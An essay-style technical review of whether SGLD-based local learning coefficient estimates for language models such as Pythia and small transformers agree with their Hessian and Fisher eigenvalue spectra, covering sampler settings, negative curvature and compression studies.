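The estimate for the 1/i spectrum also depends strongly on the settings. Raising nβh₁/γ from 100 to 1,000 increases it from about 720 to 6,000. Ji and colleagues found that the estimate also keeps growing with nβ in Pythia-1B, because its spectrum has no gap. When the threshold is far above h₁, the estimate is the trace times nβ/(2γ) rather than a count of directions.

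### Negative eigenvalues and slopes

The definition of λ requires a local minimum. *From Global to Local* (2025) states that the estimator is defined when no point in the chosen neighborhood has a lower loss than w*, and no point with the same loss has a lower λ. A single negative eigenvalue violates the first condition. For example, if the loss is x² − y², the region with loss below ε always includes two wedges around the y-axis where the loss is negative. The region's area does not shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent would be 0, whatever the curvature in the other directions.

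In the quadratic formula, an eigenvalue of −κ contributes

−½ · nβκ / (γ − nβκ).

With nβ = 100 and κ = 1, this is −0.5 at γ = 200 and −50 at γ = 101, which cancels the contribution of 100 fully counted directions. At γ = 100 or below, the Gaussian distribution no longer exists. The sampler drifts away from w* until higher-order terms in the loss stop it, and the estimate then describes a different region.

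Raising γ prevents the drift but also raises the threshold. To contain the sampler, γ/(nβ) must exceed κ, so positive eigenvalues smaller than κ each contribute less than ¼. In the 70-billion-parameter model that Granziol measured, the most negative Ritz value was nearly four times as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. If those values are accurate, a γ large enough to contain the sampler would limit even the largest positive eigenvalue to a contribution of about 0.1.

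A slope at the sampler's center can also make the estimate negative, even if all the curvature is positive. Ji and colleagues work this out for the loss ½(u − b)², with the sampler centered at u = 0 rather than at the minimum, u = b. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimate is about 0.5 − 50b², so it falls to roughly zero at b = 0.1. This happens because the draws gather around the minimum, where the loss is lower than at the center. When γ is small, the estimate falls by nearly nβ times the loss that training could still remove. This reduction could be large for a model that is still improving.

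One remedy is to replace the training loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, where the Hessian is the Fisher matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. Ji and colleagues use this divergence, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar "behavioral loss". The learning coefficient can be larger under such a loss than under the training loss, but not smaller, because a change that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave the training loss the same but always raises the divergence.

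With the KL divergence, the rank bounds usually coincide too. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is exactly half the rank of the Fisher matrix if the derivatives of the predictions have constant rank near the checkpoint. For an analytic model on fixed inputs, the rank can fall below its maximum only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Almost every checkpoint would then have the same λ, half the maximum rank that the architecture and inputs allow. If the estimate of λ changes between two such checkpoints, the change must come from the sizes of the eigenvalues, higher-order terms at the scale of the sampling, or sampling errors.

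## Do learning-coefficient estimates in language models agree with the spectra?

Estimates of the learning coefficient agree almost exactly with the Fisher spectrum if the sampler stays close to the trained parameters. In the main published experiments on language models, the sampler seems to have moved much too far away for the two to agree. The estimates still change along with what the models learn, but what they measure is an open question.

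### A small language model through training

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They estimated the learning coefficient at checkpoints over 50,000 steps and placed a boundary between stages wherever the smoothed curve of estimates leveled off.

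| Stage | Steps | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | common longer sequences, use of position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | attention to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | nothing significant found | −0.34 | +1.77 |

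(An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it there.)

Separate tests showed what the model learned in each stage. For example, its predictions matched token-pair frequencies most closely around step 900. Five runs with different random seeds all went through stages LM1 to LM4.

However, the sampled models were much worse than the checkpoints. The estimate equals nβ times the average increase in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled models, and Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7. The changes in the estimate shown in the table add up to almost 58. So unless the estimate started out negative, the samples at the end of training had an average loss at least about 2.7 higher than the trained model's. The model's loss had fallen by only 2.1 since step 900, so the samples predicted text worse, on average, than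 the model did at step 900.

The paper calculates nβ as n/log n with n = 100, because that was the largest batch that fit in memory. This gives nβ of about 22. The standard choice is to set n to the size of the dataset, here a million lines of text, which would give about 72,000 and lower the curvature threshold γ/(nβ) more than 3,000-fold. The paper gives γ as 100 in the text and 200 in a table, so the threshold is either 4.6 or 9.2. We can't apply the quadratic formula because the paper has no Hessian measurements for the language model.

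The small dip in LM3 is hard to interpret. It corresponds to a change of only 0.07 in the average loss of the samples. The model's loss still had 0.7 to fall at the end of that stage, so the sampler could have produced the dip by finding slightly better parameters nearby. The dip might also reflect a real simplification of the model, as Hoogland and colleagues suggest.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the learning-coefficient estimate with the Hessian in a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, that learned linear regression from examples in its input. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue sometimes moved with the estimate and sometimes against it, and they revealed only one of the four boundaries between training stages. They conclude that the estimate captures degeneracy that these curvature measures miss.

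This doesn't show that the estimate contains anything beyond the spectrum, because the quadratic formula's estimate can also move in the opposite direction from the trace. Their settings for this model put the threshold at a curvature of 1. Suppose one eigenvalue falls from 100 to 50 while ten others rise from 0.1 to 1. The trace falls from 101 to 60, but the formula's estimate rises from 0.95 to 2.99. A fairer comparison would use the whole spectrum rather than the trace alone.

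### Single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of model but let the sampler change only one head's weights at a time. The resulting curves fell into groups that matched the heads' functions. Heads with low estimates at the end of training followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorized more token sequences.

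The two induction heads had nearly identical learning-coefficient estimates on ordinary text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn, and the examples on which performance dropped most supported the prediction.

We can't compare these results directly with blockwise curvature, because the curvature studies pooled matrices of one type across many heads, while each estimate here covers all of one head's matrices together. Running the estimator separately on each head's query-key and value-output weights would allow a closer comparison. If value-output weights have higher curvature than query-key weights in this model, as others found in other models, they should also have higher estimates.

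The choice of sampler also affects the estimates. *From Global to Local* estimated the learning coefficients of single heads at four step sizes, using both standard SGLD and a version that adapts the step size for each parameter. The adaptive version gave more consistent curves and returned invalid numbers when the step was too large, whereas standard SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning.

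### Compression of the Pythia models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares learning-coefficient estimates with how well Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters withstand compression. The main test rounds every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and finds the smallest number of values that keeps the increase in loss below 0.5. This number rose linearly with the estimate over a wide range of training checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 in fits that excluded some checkpoints.

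The results for other kinds of compression were less regular:

- When the study replaced weight matrices with low-rank versions, models with higher estimates mostly needed more parameters, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model flattened late in training.
- Models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the relationship was more complicated.
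- The study also removed random attention heads and retrained the models for 1,000 steps. The loss curves were too irregular to compare with the estimates.

The study presents the linear fits as an independent check on the estimates. But the number of values needed for rounding rises during training, and so does the estimate in all but the smallest models. The study notes that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so any quantity that grew smoothly during training could fit well. Both the rounding test and the sampling method also disturb the weights and measure the damage, so we would expect some correlation even if neither had much to do with the learning coefficient.

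The fits do not confirm the study's formula for compression either. In that formula, the number of bits needed per parameter is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the allowed increase in loss. With λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.00000004 bits, but storing each weight as one of only two values takes one bit. The formula describes very small ε, so it may not apply at 0.5, but in that case it doesn't explain the straight lines.

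### Why are the estimates only in the hundreds?

An appendix to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists three serious problems with the estimator. Some neural networks violate the conditions of the theorems that guarantee SGLD's accuracy. The results depend on the inverse temperature, and the only value with a theoretical justification makes sampling unstable. The estimates for Pythia are "on the order of hundreds", which the paper calls unrealistic for models with millions to billions of parameters.

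The estimates could hardly have been much larger, because the study used nβ = 30. At that setting, an estimate of 300 means that the samples' average loss was 10 above the checkpoint's. Giving every token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability would result in a loss of 10.8. If the 6.9-billion-parameter model had no degeneracy, λ would be 3.45 billion, and the estimator could return this value only if the average loss rose by 115 million. Keeping that rise to 0.1 would require an nβ of about 35 billion.

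The low values are therefore not evidence of real degeneracy. The best-resolved spectrum also suggests the true coefficient is far larger, at least when the loss is the divergence from the model's own predictions. In the 168-million-parameter transformer that Halder and colleagues measured, at most 22% of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues can be exactly zero, because each zero would count fully in their smooth count, so the rank is at least 131 million and λ is at least 65 million. This is a different model from Pythia-160M, but it is about the same size.

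The threshold might explain the values instead. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, it is a curvature of 10. If the quadratic formula held and no eigenvalue were negative, an estimate of 300 would mean that at most 1,200 eigenvalues exceed 10, since each of those contributes at least ¼. If the eigenvalues were inversely proportional to their rank, the formula would give 300 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters when the largest eigenvalue was about 310, and for one with 14 million parameters when it was about 480. The formula can therefore produce estimates in the hundreds at any of these sizes even if no eigenvalue is zero.

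We can't properly check whether the estimates agree with the spectra, because nobody seems to have published both a whole-model spectrum and a learning-coefficient estimate for the same Pythia checkpoint on the same text. The 1-billion-parameter Llama that Li and colleagues measured had a largest eigenvalue of about 6 after 3-bit training. If Pythia-1B were similar, no eigenvalue would reach the threshold, and a learning-coefficient estimate of 300 would require a trace of at least 6,000.

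Other results confirm that the settings affect the estimates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that one trained model's estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) bound how much the estimate can change when the data distribution is simplified, but their bound requires the threshold γ/(nβ) to exceed the largest Hessian eigenvalue. They cite a largest eigenvalue of 150 for a small image classifier, well above the thresholds in the language-model studies. If the threshold were high enough to meet this condition, every eigenvalue would contribute less than ¼ to the estimate.

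The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the loss rises by several units and a quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold that far from the checkpoint. With γ = 300, a weight that has no effect on the loss would eventually move about 0.06 in either direction, which is three times a typical weight of 0.02.

For the largest models, the sampler probably also stopped too soon. Plain SGLD needs 1/(ηγ) steps to spread along a flat direction. That is 33 steps for Pythia-410M, where the sampler ran for 200, but about 1,100 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it ran for 100. Even in those 100 steps, a weight would move by about 0.017, nearly its own size. The study used adaptive step sizes, which could change these numbers a lot. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* likewise criticizes SGLD-based estimators for needing many epochs to settle.

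### Estimates and Fisher spectra in the same model

Ji and colleagues measured both learning coefficients and Fisher spectra in Pythia-1B. They computed a separate Fisher spectrum for each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs at all 154 public checkpoints, using 32 Lanczos steps per random vector. The input text consisted of nested brackets, and the loss was the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions at positions where a closing bracket came next.

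They defined a region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.02. For random changes of about 2.5% of a typical weight, the average loss typically matched the Fisher approximation to within 0.04%. At one higher setting of nβ/γ, they calculated that fourth-order terms would typically correct the quadratic formula by 0.03%. Inside this region, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the Fisher spectrum.

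Standard SGLD left the region, moving each weight by several times its typical size. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the localization enough to prevent this, the loss hardly influenced the samples. After adjustment for other variables, the SGLD estimates followed the size of the fourth-order terms during training (partial correlation 0.50) but not the Fisher trace (−0.07).

The estimates only partly agree with the spectra. A well-localized estimate agrees with the Fisher spectrum but adds little information beyond it, while the standard estimate contains additional information from parameter values where the model behaves differently.

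The Fisher spectra also show that the estimate depends strongly on the settings. Over the upper part of the range, the estimate from the quadratic formula grew roughly as (nβ/γ)^0.6, so raising nβ/γ a hundredfold would raise it about 16-fold.

The trends over training may also differ. The Fisher trace of every component fell during training, typically by a factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. In the compression study, the whole-model learning-coefficient estimate for Pythia-1B rose smoothly between steps 2,000 and 90,000. The two sets of measurements used different text, losses and ranges of checkpoints, so they don't necessarily conflict. Computing the Fisher trace on text from the Pile at the same checkpoints would show whether they conflict.

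### How spectra can improve the estimates

The largest eigenvalue h₁ limits the sampler's step size η. On a quadratic loss, SGLD is stable only if η(nβh₁ + γ) is below 4, and at half that limit the variance along the steepest direction is twice its correct value. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for the language model, directions with curvature above about 180 would be unstable. Measuring h₁ first would avoid some of the trial and error in choosing η.

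One Lanczos run also gives the quadratic formula's value for every combination of γ and nβ. Researchers could report this value next to the sampled estimate, as Ji and colleagues do, to show how much of the estimate comes from curvature. Even for large models, a fairly short run may be enough. It can't resolve the tail, but eigenvalues far below the threshold contribute in proportion to their size, so only their sum matters.

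Negative curvature is also easy to check for, since a few dozen Lanczos steps would usually find a Hessian eigenvalue below −10. At the Pythia settings, a single such eigenvalue would make the sampler drift away from the checkpoint.

A spectrum can't give the exact rank, because even the 1,200-step runs of Meterez and colleagues don't separate the smallest eigenvalues from zero. It also can't give the learning coefficient of a general loss, which the rank only bounds.

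### Are changes in the estimate informative?

Defenders of the estimator rely on comparisons between estimates rather than on their absolute values. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the values in transformers, but have reason to believe that the estimates rank two heads correctly. The compression study compares checkpoints of one model using the same settings, on the hypothesis that any bias then affects them all similarly. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* also found that, in small ReLU networks, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a full-gradient sampler that needs more computation.

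Estimates made with identical settings can have different biases. Suppose a weight matrix doubles in scale during training, but a later normalization cancels its scale. The model makes the same predictions and the true λ is unchanged, but the curvature with respect to that matrix falls to a quarter. If the eigenvalues of that curvature are all far below the threshold, the matrix's contribution to the estimate also falls to about a quarter.

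A trend shared by the whole model can also look like a finding about one component. Ji and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.51 between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect, which they measured by removing its output. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across all components. The quadratic formula at a very low threshold was more specific to individual components, with a correlation of 0.40 for the component's own effect and 0.13 for the median effect. Even with this measure, the correlation was only 0.09 for the components that the model uses to match brackets.

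One of their results favors the defenders. The SGLD estimates tracked the model's progress in learning to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did. Together with the repeatable stages in the small language model, this suggests that changes in the estimate can reveal learning that measures of local curvature don't detect.

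The learning coefficient λ itself may not have changed. Under a KL loss on fixed inputs, almost all checkpoints of an analytic model have the same λ, and the samples were too far from the checkpoints to measure it. The estimate may be more useful as a measure of how well a model withstands large random changes to its weights. If so, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and recording the increase in loss might reveal the same stages with much less computation.
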